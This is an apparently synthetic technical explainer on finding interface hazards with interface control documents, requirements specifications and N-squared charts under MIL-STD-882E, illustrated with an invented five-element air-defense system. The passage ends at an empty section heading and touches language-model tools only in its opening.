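# Using interface control documents and N-squared charts to find interface hazards, in defense systems and in language-model tools

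## Interfaces, interface hazards and the analyses that look for them

An interface is a boundary between two elements of a system across which data, power, commands or physical effects pass. A radar and the computer that uses its measurements share an interface, as do a generator and the equipment it powers. In defense programs, the two sides often belong to different companies, and each knows its own equipment much better than the other's, so the program documents what crosses the boundary and has both sides agree to it. Safety engineers go through the same documents item by item and work out how each thing that crosses the boundary could go wrong and whom that could hurt. Language models that call software tools also come with a written interface description for each tool, but it is an open question how much of this analysis those descriptions can support.

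### A system with eleven flows

The example here is an invented air-defense system with five elements. A radar detects and tracks aircraft. A fire-control computer predicts where a target is going and calculates when to launch. An operator watches a console and decides whether to shoot. A launcher holds the missiles, and a power unit supplies power to the other four elements. Eleven flows pass between these elements, where a flow is one item that passes one way across an interface.

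| From | To | Flow | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power unit | Radar | Power | Runs the radar |
| Power unit | Computer | Power | Runs the computer |
| Power unit | Console | Power | Runs the console |
| Power unit | Launcher | Power | Runs the launcher |
| Radar | Computer | Track data | Gives the position and speed of each aircraft |
| Computer | Radar | Cue command | Points the radar at a patch of sky |
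| Computer | Console | Display data | Shows the operator the tracks and the proposed target |
| Console | Computer | Fire consent | Carries the operator's permission to shoot |
| Computer | Launcher | Arm command | Readies a missile |
| Computer | Launcher | Fire command | Launches it |
| Launcher | Computer | Launcher status | Reports whether the launcher is safe, armed, empty or faulty |

Seven interfaces carry the eleven flows, since the boundary between computer and launcher carries three of them and two others carry two each. Even this bare list has some safety information. No flow runs between the console and the launcher, so the operator's consent goes only as far as the computer, and nothing in the list shows how the launcher could distinguish a fire command the operator consented to from one the operator didn't. The computer also sends the arm command, so a single computer fault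 could in principle produce both the arm and fire commands.

The list covers only what the designers meant to pass between elements. Radio energy from the radar also reaches the launcher, where it might set off an electrically fired igniter. This danger is known in US practice as HERO (hazards of electromagnetic radiation to ordnance). Because the energy crosses a boundary between two elements, it meets the definition of an interface even though no designer intended it.

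### Mishaps, hazards and interface hazards

American programs take their safety vocabulary from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that engineers know by its number, MIL-STD-882E. A mishap in this vocabulary is an event, or a series of events, that ends in unintentional death, injury or illness, or in unintentional damage to equipment, property or the environment. The qualifier matters for weapons. A missile that destroys the hostile aircraft at which the crew aimed it is not a mishap, and a missile that leaves the launcher while two soldiers are reloading it is. (Environmental harm is the exception: it counts even when it comes from a planned event.)

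A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, such as an armed launcher with people in front of it. Its causal factor is the mechanism that triggers it, which here might be an arm command that the computer sent during maintenance.

An interface hazard is a hazard whose cause arises at an interface or crosses one. The Department defines 49 terms in the standard, but not "interface" or "interface hazard", so each program has to decide what counts as either.

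Suppose the radar team reports bearings clockwise from true north, but the computer team wrote its software for bearings measured from the nose of the vehicle. The radar and the computer each pass their own tests. When the crew connects them, the launcher turns to the wrong part of the sky, although no component has failed. The cause is at the interface. Now suppose the radar's processor freezes and keeps sending the last track it computed. The messages are well formed and arrive on time, and the computer directs a missile at a place the aircraft has already left. The fault is inside the radar, but it causes harm through the track data. A corroded latch that drops a missile on a loader's foot is a hazard of the launcher alone, and inspectors can find it by examining only the launcher.

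The Department grades mishaps by severity. The top category, Catastrophic, covers any death, any permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $10 million or more. The next category, Critical, includes permanent partial disability and injuries that could put three or more people in hospital. A function is safety-critical if its failure or incorrect operation would directly result in a mishap of either category. Launching a missile clearly qualifies, so the fire command deserves more of an analyst's time than, for example, the cue command.

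### The documents and the chart

Three kinds of document describe an interface, and they differ mostly in when engineers write them and for whom. System engineers write an interface requirements specification (IRS) before the design is settled, to specify what the interface must do. For the launcher, it might set the longest acceptable delay between a fire command and the launcher's response. The designers on both sides work to it. An interface design description (IDD) describes how the software teams then designed the interface, down to the messages and fields, and is mainly useful to programmers and testers. The interface control document (ICD) is the agreed description of the interface and binds both sides, so neither the computer's maker nor the launcher's can alter the fire command without going through change control. Integrators rely on it when they connect the equipment, and safety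 engineers use its entries on content, units and timing. Programs do not always use the three names consistently, and a document with "control" in its title may contain mostly requirements.

An N-squared chart is a square table with the elements on the diagonal and the flows between them in the other cells. For five elements it has 25 cells, of which 20 can hold flows. Systems engineers draw it to see all the connections on one page. The chart is not a binding agreement, and it is only as accurate and complete as the list used to draw it.

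### Where US practice calls for interface review

When a contract invokes MIL-STD-882E and names no tasks, the contractor must follow only the definitions and the general requirements. One line in the general requirements covers interfaces, requiring the search for hazards to include "system interfaces (to include human interfaces)". More detailed requirements are in the numbered tasks, each of which binds the contractor only if the government writes it into the contract. A program can therefore comply with the standard after doing very little to look for hazards at its interfaces.

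The edition in force in October 2026 appears to be 882E with Change 1. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), dates the change to 27 September 2023 and lists that version as active and most current. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited it on 1 May 2026, in a safety supplement for its ground-test center, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, that the change concerned civilian harm. The task wording discussed below comes from the 2012 text, so anyone working to a contract should compare it with Change 1.

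A successor to 882E has been under discussion for some years. DeLuca and Vega reported that by October 2024 a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The joint working group above it could still recommend that the Department revise the standard, cancel it, or adopt a non-government one. If the joint group recommends revision and the Defense Standardization Council approves, the Air Force will prepare 882F in increments, with an 882G to follow. The Department does not appear to have issued an 882F as of early October 2026. On its undated page *System Safety Engineering*, the same Pentagon office cites autonomous systems, artificial intelligence and the growing volume of software as reasons to develop the discipline further.

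Task 204, the subsystem hazard analysis, covers one subsystem at a time. The contractor looks for failure modes, human errors, timing errors and inadvertent functioning, and has to describe the subsystem's boundaries. The word "interface" does not appear in the task. The closest instruction is to consider "functional relationships between components and equipment comprising each subsystem", which covers interfaces within the subsystem, such as the one between the launcher's control board and its firing circuit. A Task 204 analysis of the launcher could well find that a short circuit would fire a missile without any command. It could also find that the launcher acts on a fire command while its loading door is open, because that is the launcher's own behavior. It would probably miss that the computer repeats the fire command whenever the launcher's status message arrives late, because the computer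 is a different subsystem and the repeat is dangerous only if the launcher treats it as a new command.

Task 205, the system hazard analysis, covers hazards of that sort. Its stated purposes include finding hazards "associated with the subsystem interfaces and faults" that earlier work missed, and finding hazards in the integrated design, including its software. The contractor must cover human interfaces and the interfaces of equipment that the program bought off the shelf or the government supplied. Covering this equipment is hard because the maker of an off-the-shelf radar, for example, may never have written an ICD for this customer. The Department of Defense therefore lists technical data on such items among the things the government should supply with the contract, where applicable.

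Task 205 also requires analysts to consider coinciding events, including common-cause failures, where one fault disables several things together. In the example, a brief drop in voltage from the power unit could restart the computer and the launcher at the same moment. The launcher might then come back armed while the computer treats it as safe. An analyst who examined the power flows one at a time could miss this.

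Tasks 204, 205 and 209 all require the contractor to treat the human as a component that receives inputs and initiates outputs. The operator's input is the display data shown on the screen, and the output is fire consent. Where the analyst draws the boundary affects which task covers a problem. If the operator counts as part of the console, a misread screen is internal to the console and falls under Task 204. If the operator is a separate element, the screen is an interface and falls under Task 205. For simplicity, the example counts the operator as part of the console. Either way, the safety argument should not rely too heavily on fire consent. The Department of the Air Force puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications at 0.001 to 0.1, a range it attributes only to "statistics". When a human action is one of the main safeguards against a hazard, the test center's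 analysts may not rate the probability of the mishap lower than level C, the third-highest of the standard's probability levels.

Task 209, the system-of-systems hazard analysis, applies when separate systems work together to provide a capability, and it looks for hazards that would not exist without the connection. For example, the fire-control computer might start to receive tracks from another unit's radar over a link with a two-second delay. The delay hardly matters to the other unit, which may use its tracks only to warn people to take cover. But an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 500 meters in two seconds, and an error of that size matters a good deal to a missile. Task 209 requires the contractor to trace every such hazard to the places in the architecture, the interfaces, the data and the stakeholders involved. This requirement to link hazards to interfaces is more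 explicit than any in the other two tasks, and an analyst can hardly meet it without an organized record of what passes across each interface.

Of the other tasks that touch on interfaces, Task 208, the functional hazard analysis, is the closest to a flow-by-flow review. The Department added it in 2012, along with Task 209. It calls for a functional description of the interfaces between subsystems and components, including their connections, inputs and outputs. The contractor then considers what happens if a function is lost, degraded, or performed out of time or out of sequence, and should note both the next effect and the final mishap. Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis, has a similar set of prompts for software commands (inadvertent, missing, untimely, of the wrong magnitude), which resemble what safety engineers call guide words. Under Task 203, once an analyst has turned a hazard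 into a design requirement, the contractor must carry that requirement into the specifications, including the interface requirements specification (IRS). An ICD or IRS is therefore both an input to the safety work and one of the places where its results are recorded.

None of Tasks 204, 205 and 209 prescribes an ICD review or an N-squared chart. If the contract for a Task 204 or 205 analysis directs no technique, the contractor proposes one and the program manager approves it. The test center requires its analysts to describe the system and human interfaces in every hazard analysis and to attach, where applicable, a block diagram or other graphic that helps reviewers examine them. Leaving the choice of technique open is sensible given how much systems differ, but a contractor could answer Task 205 with a few pages on the interfaces that everyone already worries about. A reviewer would have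 no easy way to see which interfaces the analyst had skipped unless the analysis included a complete list of flows.

The UK Ministry of Defence sets the corresponding requirements in Defence Standard 00-056, which relies more on a safety case than on numbered tasks. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

### The order of work

The analysis has five steps. First, the analyst lists every flow in the interface documents with its source, destination and content, as in the table of eleven flows. Second, the analyst charts the flows, because a flow missing from the list shows up on the chart as an empty cell where an engineer would expect an entry. Third, the analyst derives hazards by asking how each flow could fail and what would follow, for example if the fire command arrived twice. Fourth, the analyst traces each failure through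 the other elements until it either causes a mishap or is stopped. A frozen radar track, for example, leads to a launch only if it gets past both the computer and the operator. Finally, the analyst checks for anything the first four steps missed, such as the radar's energy falling on the launcher, and adds it to the list.

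## Turning interface documents into a list of flows

Most entries in the list of flows come from documents that engineers wrote for other purposes. On a US defense contract, the government orders such a document by citing a data item description, a standard form that specifies its required contents. The forms for the IRS and the IDD are long lists of fields. The form for the ICD is much shorter, so an analyst who asks for an ICD may get a full set of message tables or little more than an index.

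### What each document contains

The Navy's *Interface Requirements Specification (IRS)* (1999), numbered DI-IPSC-81434A, sets out the form for an IRS. For each interface, the writer names the elements on both sides and marks which have fixed characteristics and which are still in development. Safety engineers can use this to see where a fix is possible. For example, if the radar is an off-the-shelf product with a fixed interface, any correction must be made on the computer's side.

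The writer then describes each data element, including its units, range, accuracy, timing, sequencing, source and recipients. Similar entries cover whole messages, the communication link and the protocol. The protocol entries include legality checks, error control and recovery procedures. The writer can also mark safety-critical requirements. But these entries are all required only "as applicable", so a writer who gives no thought to error recovery can leave it out. Under the Navy's rule on detail, an IRS covers the characteristics on which the buyer's acceptance depends, and anything the buyer is willing to leave to the developer goes into a design description.

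The form for the IDD, *Interface Design Document (IDD)* (1994), has almost the same fields, but here the entries are the characteristics that designers chose in order to meet the IRS. Suppose the IRS requires the radar to report a target's distance to within 10 meters. The IDD might then specify a 16-bit whole number that counts in steps of 2 meters. The largest number that fits is 65,535, which corresponds to about 131 kilometers. If the radar can detect an aircraft at 150 kilometers and the software lets the count wrap around to zero, the computer will place that aircraft at about 19 kilometers. An analyst could not find this hazard in the IRS, because the choice of 16 bits came later. (A revised edition of the form was still current in 2021, according to the US Military's *Interface Design Description (IDD)* (2021), a validation notice.)

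Two instructions that appear in both forms are especially useful for hazard work. The writer must note any differences between what the two sides expect of the same data, such as its size or frequency. Such a difference is often already a hazard. The writer must also phrase any statement about a system outside the document's scope as an assumption. For example, an assumption in the computer's IRS that another unit's radar sends fresh tracks does not oblige that unit to send them. The analyst should copy each assumption into the list and find out whether anyone on the other side has agreed to it.

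The ICD form, by contrast, left the format to the contractor in its 2000 edition, *Interface Control Document (ICD)*. That edition required a list of all approved interface information, a revision record, a cross-reference to the equipment, a description of how the pieces relate, and links to the actual documentation, but not units, ranges or timing. Its replacement, EverySpec's *DI-SESS-81248B, Data Item Description (DID)* (2015), still has the stated purpose of recording all the interface information that the project generates. NPFC's catalogue entry for the replacement, *Interface Control Document (ICD)* (2015), lists it as active and one page long. The values that bind both sides may therefore be in drawings and tables that the ICD only references, so the analyst needs those as well. Programs that want more uniformity can use SAE International's *AS5658A Platform/Subsystem Common Interface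 Control Document Format* (2016), which sets common technical sections for ICDs between a platform and its subsystems.

The inconsistent naming goes beyond these three titles. *Everything you wanted to know about interfaces, but were afraid to ask* (Wheatcraft, 2010) lists half a dozen names that organizations give to the document that defines an interface, and reports no real standard among them. The stated purpose of the Department of Justice's ICD template is to specify requirements, so a document written from it is closer to an IRS. A document's contents and approval status are a safer guide to what it is than its title.

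### What exists at each design review

A program holds a preliminary design review to check that the chosen design can meet the requirements, and later a critical design review to check that the detailed design is ready to build. *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control*, a NASA reference publication (Lalli, Kastner and Hartt, 1997), recommends that initial ICDs have 80% of their detail at the preliminary review and 99% near the critical review.

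| Point in the program | Usual state of the documents | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before preliminary review | IRS written, ICD in early draft | List sources, destinations and purposes, find the flows that could lead to a mishap, and propose safety requirements |
| Preliminary review | ICD about 80% complete, IDD often in draft | Fill in most of each record and request the missing failure behavior |
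| Critical review | ICD about 99% complete, IDD largely complete | Check units, ranges and timing field by field, and confirm that the safety requirements reached the design |
| After critical review | Approved changes and test results | Update the records and reopen the hazards affected |

The percentages are targets for how much detail an ICD contains, and they don't account for how much that detail matters. An ICD could be 99% complete and still lack the launcher's response to a repeated fire command. It may also differ from the equipment as built.

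Lalli and colleagues call a missing item of interface information a void. Each void gets an identifier, a supplier, a user and a due date, and where possible the two sides agree on temporary bounds. In one of the manual's examples, a guidance system sends pulses to a launch vehicle's telemetry system, but the designers have not yet settled the minimum pulse size. Both sides work with a temporary range of 9 volts plus or minus 2, and the guidance team must supply the final value 45 days after its preliminary review.

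These bounds let safety work start early. If the launcher's response time is a void with bounds of 100 and 300 milliseconds, the analyst can test each hazard at whichever bound is worse. If a void without bounds affects a safety-critical function, the analyst should press for bounds before the due date.

Some records will be complete sooner than others. Wheatcraft explains that the owner of an existing system can describe its interfaces from the start, while two systems in development may not have final details until the design is complete. In the air-defense example, the radar's records might be nearly full on the first day and the launcher's half empty. Even a full record for an existing radar has a weakness, because its owner may have written the document without knowing the new computer would exist.

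### The fields of an interface record

Hazard analysis needs one record for each flow, and a single message can contain more than one flow. If a message can carry either an arm code or a fire code, the analyst should make two records, because a mistaken firing does far more harm than a mistaken arming. A message with several recipients also needs a record for each recipient, since each may react differently to an error.

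The record begins with the source, destination and content. Content includes what the data mean as well as their name. For example, "bearing" is not enough without the direction from which the radar measures it. Units, range and accuracy come next. Rate is how often the flow occurs, and latency is how long it takes to arrive. One can be good while the other is bad, as when a radar sends ten tracks a second, each two seconds old. Ordering covers what must come before or after the flow.

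The remaining fields are initial state, which is what the receiver holds or assumes before anything arrives; behavior on loss or invalid data, which is what each side does when the flow stops or a value fails a check; and preconditions, which must be true before the receiver acts. It also helps to note each entry's source document and revision, and to write "open" where there is no answer, because a reader might take a blank to mean that the field does not apply.

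Most of these fields correspond to entries in the IRS and IDD forms, but initial state and preconditions have no entries of their own. The closest are an entry on how the two sides establish a connection and an instruction to show which requirements depend on the system's states and modes. Error control and recovery have an entry, but it is grouped with protocols, so a writer is likely to think of garbled messages and not of a well-formed fire command that the launcher should reject. These three fields are therefore the most likely to be missing from an ICD, and an ICD that follows only its own form could lack all the others too.

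Power flows may be easier to complete in this respect. For electrical power, Lalli and colleagues list interruption time, transients, and standby and casualty provisions as well as voltage and frequency, so an engineer who follows the list has to consider what happens when the power fails.

### The record for the fire command

The system and the values below are invented. The values show how the record for the fire command might look after the IRS and then after the ICD.

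| Field | After the IRS | After the ICD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Computer | Computer | Settled in IRS |
| Destination | Launcher | Launcher | Settled in IRS |
| Content | Order to launch one missile | Command code, missile number, sequence number, time stamp, checksum | Left open by IRS in part, closed by ICD |
| Units | Open | Time stamp in milliseconds, other items are plain numbers | Left open by IRS, closed by ICD |
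| Range | Open | Missiles 1 to 4, one valid command code | Left open by IRS, closed by ICD |
| Accuracy | Open | Time stamp within 5 milliseconds of a shared clock | Left open by IRS, closed by ICD |
| Rate | Open | At most one command every 2 seconds | Left open by IRS, closed by ICD |
| Latency | Launcher responds within 200 milliseconds | 50 for the link, 150 for the launcher | Settled in IRS, divided in ICD |
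| Ordering | Only after an arm command for the same missile | Sequence number one higher than the last | Settled in IRS, check added in ICD |
| Initial state | Open | Both sides count from 1 after power-up | Left open by IRS, closed by ICD |
| Behavior on loss | Open | Open | Still open |
| Behavior on invalid data | Open | Launcher discards a message with a bad checksum | Partly open |
| Preconditions | Missile armed | Missile armed | Partly open |

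The makers of the computer and the launcher could build working equipment from the ICD column, but the open entries still matter. Suppose the computer sends a fire command, receives no status message, and repeats the command. If the repeat has the old sequence number, the launcher can recognize it and ignore it. If the repeat has a new number, the launcher can't distinguish it from an order for another launch. The ICD doesn't specify which number the computer uses.

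The entry for initial state looks complete, but it also leaves a question open. A brief drop in voltage might restart the launcher but not the computer. The launcher would then expect command number 1 and receive, say, number 8. It could refuse the command, which would leave the crew unable to shoot, or it could accept any number after a restart, including that of an old command still waiting in the link. The makers have to choose, and choosing before the critical design review costs less than choosing after it.

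The ICD lists an armed missile as a precondition but not a closed loading door, and it has no field for evidence of the operator's consent. Both gaps should be recorded as open items, even if the launcher's designers have dealt with the door in their own documents.

### Why an ICD can leave out failure behavior

An ICD is meant to ensure that the two sides of an interface are compatible. Lalli and colleagues want it to control the interface's design, not the system's functional performance or the equipment's internal workings. Their test is whether a reader could establish from the ICD alone that the two sides will fit and work together. A launcher that accepts every well-formed fire command would pass this test no matter how it handles a repeated command.

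One of the manual's examples, a table of the signals that a Centaur upper stage sends to arm a satellite's safety-inhibit circuits, shows the result. The main signal for the satellite's engines comes 10 seconds after the stage's second engine cutoff, with a tolerance of half a second. It lasts about 3 seconds, and a backup signal follows at 17 seconds. The table gives each signal's switch number, timing, duration and function, which is what the satellite's designers need to receive it. It has no column for what the satellite should do if an arm signal comes before the cutoff, which is probably the most important case for a hazard analyst.

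Wheatcraft gives another reason for the gap. He argues that no requirement should begin with "the interface shall", because an interface is a boundary and cannot do anything. One of his examples of the mistake is a requirement for a data interface to keep working after two failures. He would place that requirement on the systems at either end. By this reasoning, the launcher's response to a lost message belongs in the launcher's requirements document, where the computer's maker may never see it. The analyst therefore needs the requirements documents of both systems as well as the ICD.

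The NASA manual's best-known finding seems to suggest that ICDs could be even shorter. After looking at how federal agencies control interfaces, Lalli and colleagues reported that the information needed to define and control an interface rarely exceeded 50 percent of any ICD. They do not say how many documents they examined or how they counted, so the figure is better read as the judgment of experienced engineers than as a measurement. They also expected the manual's method to reduce the paper and data involved by as much as half.

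A drawing in the manual supports the finding. It covers an electronics box that astronauts or robots must be able to replace in orbit. It does not show how far the bolts stick out, so the designer of the supporting structure cannot tell how deep to make the holes. It also lacks most of the dimensions needed to line up the connectors. The drawing still looks fairly complete at first sight, and it includes details of the bolt holes that nobody outside the box team needs. Lalli and colleagues blame such omissions on designers' reluctance to commit themselves, since anything in an ICD becomes harder to change. They recommend that the custodian, who maintains the ICD, be independent of the design organization.

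Shortening ICDs need not remove the little they contain about failure. Lalli and colleagues define an interface as a design feature of one piece of equipment that affects a design feature of another. The launcher's treatment of repeated commands fits this definition because it determines whether the computer can safely resend a command. The manual's checklist for compatibility analysis also includes error recovery, startup and shutdown sequences, and illegal values. An analyst can reasonably ask for these entries while agreeing that the details of the bolt holes should be removed.

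### Baselines, working groups and change notices

A baseline is an approved version of a document. In the NASA procedure, the program manager or a designated authority signs the ICD, which then becomes the only official definition of the interface. Lalli and colleagues advise signing it as soon as the drawings contain 10% of the needed information, so that both sides work from one copy with a list of what is missing. Each later change needs the same approval. A baseline gives the analyst a fixed version to cite, but a signature on a document that is 10% complete doesn't show that the interface is safe.

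In an interface control working group, the organizations on each side of an interface settle its details. SAE International makes these groups responsible for controlling the interface, resolving problems and assessing impacts. Lalli and colleagues insist that members have the authority to commit their organizations. A safety engineer has good reason to attend, because both makers have to decide open entries such as the computer's resend rule.

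Anyone on the project can request a change. The custodian evaluates its technical effect and, if the change seems justified, issues a proposed change notice that gives the old and new versions and the reasons. Reviewers then have up to 30 working days to comment and two weeks to respond to the proposed answers, though programs can set other periods. The program may treat silence as agreement if it warned the participants beforehand. A safety office that is slow to reply could therefore approve a change without reading it.

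The request form has another safety weakness. Its entry on impact covers the redesign, testing, cost and schedule consequences of *not* approving the change, and the form has no entry for hazards. A program could fix this by adding a line for the interface records that the change affects.

The manual divides changes into two classes. Class I changes affect form, fit or function, or have large enough effects on things such as cost. They go to a configuration control board that typically includes someone from safety assurance. All other changes, such as editorial corrections and some material substitutions, are class II and usually need only the concurrence of a government representative at the plant. These classes do not quite separate hazardous changes from safe ones. For example, a new material for a connector shell might fit perfectly but let more of the radar's energy into the firing circuit.

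Any change that adds, removes or reroutes a flow should reopen the hazard analysis. So should a change to any field in the record of a flow that contributes to a hazard, even if the new value looks better. A faster fire command, for example, leaves the operator less time to cancel. Filling a void requires another review if the final value is outside the bounds the analyst used. Editorial changes can wait, provided someone has checked that they are only editorial, because correcting "ms" to "s" makes a value a thousand times larger.

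The hardest changes to catch are those that don't alter the ICD. For example, a software update might make the launcher retry a failed ignition automatically without changing any messages, so the working group would have nothing to review. The safety office should therefore also receive notice of changes in how each side behaves. For aircraft equipment, *MIL-STD-1798C* requires the contractor to keep the hazard analysis current throughout the life of the weapon system, which is hard to do if the contractor learns of changes only through the ICD.

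Lalli and colleagues propose a way to rank interface problems that stay open for a long time. Engineers rate each problem from 1 to 3 for its effect on safety and the mission, and from 1 to 4 for how poorly they understand the risk. If a problem scores above 1 for effect or above 2 for understanding, they put the item in brackets on the drawings. They keep it there until they have assessed the risk, completed the ICD change, planned the verification and obtained the signatures. A problem that seems to have a negligible effect still gets brackets if nobody understands it well, which is sensible because the estimate of its effect is then unreliable too.

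### Machine-readable definitions

Copying flows out of text and drawings by hand is slow, and the analyst has to repeat part of it after every change. US law now pushes large programs toward interface definitions that software can read. Under section 4401 of title 10 of the US Code, major defense acquisition programs must use a modular open systems approach, in which components connect through defined interfaces so that a program can replace one component without redesigning the rest.

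The Defense Standardization Program's *Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA)* summarizes two ways for the relevant interfaces to pass verification. They can comply with widely supported, consensus-based standards, if suitable ones are available. Otherwise the contractor must deliver definitions under section 804 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. According to govinfo's *Title 10*, the delivery includes the syntax and properties that govern "how values are validly passed and received", in a machine-readable format, which the statute defines as one that a computer can easily process without human intervention.

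A safety analyst may learn less from an interface's compliance with a standard than from a delivered definition of the interface. Lalli and colleagues observed in 1997 that most digital transmission standards include options that designers must choose between, and that few, if any, define the data passed. Newer standards can be more specific, but the analyst should still ask which messages and options the program selected.

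Section 804 also requires relevant contracts to include delivery of the interfaces identified as relevant in the program's acquisition strategy, according to the text in Wifcon's *Sec. 804. Implementation of Modular*. The program must document the desired function of the communication between modules. Fire control is the example given in the copy of the section at CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the code. The section also requires a default configuration that specifies which modules should communicate with which others, including modules of other weapon systems.

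The law also sets a deadline for defining interfaces. Under section 4402, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a program that uses the modular approach cannot pass Milestone B, the approval to begin full development, without a written finding that its major system interfaces are clearly defined. Bidders may have to describe interfaces even earlier. The government's sample wording for solicitations, *Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA) (10 U.S. Code § 4401)*, requires them to cover both the modular interfaces and the others. A safety engineer needs both, since a mishap can also begin at an interface that isn't modular.

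A program can extract a draft list of flows from a machine-readable definition, flag each field that has no unit or range, and compare one version with the next. If the range of missile numbers changed from 1–4 to 1–8, the program would find the change, and the analyst could go straight to the hazards that depend on that range without reading two editions of a long document side by side.

The gain is smaller for meaning and failure behavior. Suppose the radar's definition and the computer's both contain a bearing in degrees from 0 to 360. An automatic comparison would pass them even if the two teams measured from different directions, as in the earlier example, unless the definition had a field for the reference direction. Similarly, rules for passing values validly may not cover what the launcher does when no value arrives. Power supplies and stray radio energy are unlikely to appear in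 a software definition, so the analyst has to add them by hand.

The default configuration may be the most useful part for the next step because it shows which modules the designers meant to connect. The analyst can compare it with the flows the documents describe. If two modules should communicate but have no record, that points to a missing document, and a record for two modules that should not communicate may point to a hazard.

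## Building and reading an N-squared chart

A list of flows is easy to sort and update, but it makes it hard to see which pairs of elements have no connection. An N-squared chart puts the same flows into a grid with a cell for every possible connection, including those that no document describes.

### Lano's chart and its rules

Robert Lano devised the chart at TRW, an American aerospace and defense company, and first published it in an internal report in 1977. The University of Southern California hosts his original booklet on a page titled *the n2 chart*. *Entropy Metrics for System Identification and Analysis* (Simpson and Simpson, 2014) notes that Lano's approach puts a system's interfaces ahead of its functions. According to a 1990 guide from the Defense Systems Management College, which NASA reprinted in its *Systems Engineering Handbook* (1995), engineers had used the chart extensively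 for data interfaces, mostly in software, but it also works for hardware.

The engineer writes the N elements along the diagonal, from top left to bottom right. In the guide these are functions, such as tracking a target, but they can also be pieces of equipment. Each remaining cell holds whatever the element in its row sends to the element in its column, so an element's outputs are in its row and its inputs are in its column. Each row has N − 1 cells besides the diagonal one, so the chart has N(N − 1) cells for possible one-way connections.

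The guide describes the flow as clockwise. A flow to an element further down the diagonal leaves the right side of its source, runs along the row and turns down into the top of its destination. A flow to an element further up the diagonal leaves the left side of its source and turns up into the bottom of its destination.

Some engineers do the reverse and put inputs in rows and outputs in columns. DSMweb's *Reading a DSM*, an introduction to a related kind of matrix, reports that both conventions are widely used. They convey the same information, but a reader who assumes the wrong one will read every flow backwards. The mistake would be obvious in a cell labeled "fire command" but easy to miss in one marked only with a cross, so the chart should include a note saying which convention it uses.

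### The chart for the air-defense system

The chart below contains the eleven flows of the example, each labeled as data, power or a command. Rows send and columns receive.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Power unit** | Power | Power | Power | Power |
| 2 | | **Radar** | Data: tracks | | |
| 3 | | Command: cue | **Computer** | Data: display | Commands: arm, fire |
| 4 | | | Command: fire consent | **Console** | |
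| 5 | | | Data: launcher status | | **Launcher** |

Ten of the 20 off-diagonal cells are filled. They carry eleven flows because the computer sends the launcher both the arm command and the fire command.

The label for fire consent is debatable. It is a command here because the computer may launch a missile once it arrives, but an engineer who thinks of it as a record of which button the operator pressed might call it data. The label affects the analysis because people tend to ask whether data could be wrong and whether a command could come at the wrong moment. An analyst needs to ask both questions about fire consent, whichever label it has.

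Real charts soon run out of room for the names of the flows. The 1990 guide solves this by putting numbered circles in the cells and listing the flows separately. If the circles use the interface record numbers, the chart also serves as an index to those records.

### What a blank cell claims

An ICD covers a boundary that someone has already noticed. The five elements form ten pairs, seven of which have an interface that an ICD could describe. No one writes an ICD for the other three pairs (radar and console, radar and launcher, console and launcher), so even a complete set of ICDs doesn't prompt a reviewer to consider them. The chart has six cells for those pairs, all blank. The other four blank cells are the return directions to the power unit.

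Under the guide's rule, a blank square means there is no interface between the two functions. By leaving a square blank, the designers claim that nothing passes between the functions, and someone should be able to defend that claim.

| Blank cell | Claim | Question for the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Console to launcher | The operator cannot control the launcher directly | How does the operator stop a launch if the computer has frozen? |
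| Launcher to console | The operator learns the launcher's state only through the computer | Could the screen show "safe" while the launcher is armed? |
| Console to radar | The operator cannot control the radar directly | Who turns off the beam when a technician works on the antenna? |
| Radar to console | The operator sees only what the computer has processed | How would the operator notice that the computer had misplaced an aircraft? |
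| Radar to launcher | Nothing from the radar reaches the launcher | Has anyone tested the firing circuit in the radar's beam? |
| Launcher to radar | The launcher sends the radar nothing | Could the radar report the missile it has just launched as a hostile aircraft? |
| The other four elements to power unit | No element controls the power unit or reports to it | How does the crew cut the power in an emergency? |

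There may be good reasons for some of these blanks. A direct line from the console to the launcher, for example, would let the operator stop a launch without the computer, but it would also give stray signals another path to the launcher. The designers may have left it out for that reason. The blank between the radar and the launcher is a mistake, because the radar's radio energy can reach the launcher.

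Wheatcraft describes allocation analysis, which helps find suspicious blanks. When engineers allocate one requirement to two or more elements, those elements may need to interact to meet it. Suppose they allocate the requirement "no launch without the operator's consent" to the console and the launcher. The cells between those two are blank, so the launcher can meet its share of the requirement only if the computer passes on proof of consent, and the fire command does not yet include that proof.

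An empty cell can mean that there is no interface or that nobody has checked for one. To distinguish the two, the analyst can write "none" in each cell where someone has checked and found no interface, along with the reason and that person's name. The review is complete when no cells are empty.

This strict reading applies to charts of equipment. The handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering has a chart of engineering processes, *N2 Diagram of Systems Engineering Processes*, in which blanks describe typical practice, and a project can still create a relationship where the chart shows none. Before relying on a chart from another team, an analyst should find out which kind of blank it contains.

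### Checking the chart against the documents

The analyst checks that every flow in an ICD has a cell in the chart and that every filled cell has an ICD covering it. Suppose the ICD for the computer and the launcher includes a self-test command that isn't on the chart. The analyst adds it, and then has to find out whether the self-test sends current through the firing circuit. The chart might also show power going to an off-the-shelf radar for which nobody has written an electrical ICD, so nobody has agreed on what the radar does when the voltage drops.

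The first check is useless if the analyst drew the chart from the ICDs, because every flow in them will already have a cell. The chart needs an independent source. One good method is to have each team fill in only its own row and column of an empty chart. The sending and receiving teams then fill in each cell separately, and the analyst compares their answers. The launcher's team might enter an abort command from the computer in its column, because it built the launcher to accept one, while the computer's team has no such command in its row. The launcher would then have an abort function that nothing can trigger.

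Even this method fails if both teams work from the same incomplete architecture drawing. It also takes more of the engineers' time than asking one person to draw the chart, so a program with many elements might use it only for those that contribute to safety-critical functions.

Wheatcraft recommends putting N-squared charts in the interface documents. This helps safety work because a new flow then has to go through change control on the chart as well as in the text, and the safety office can quickly see which cell has changed.

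### Hubs, loops and single points of dependence

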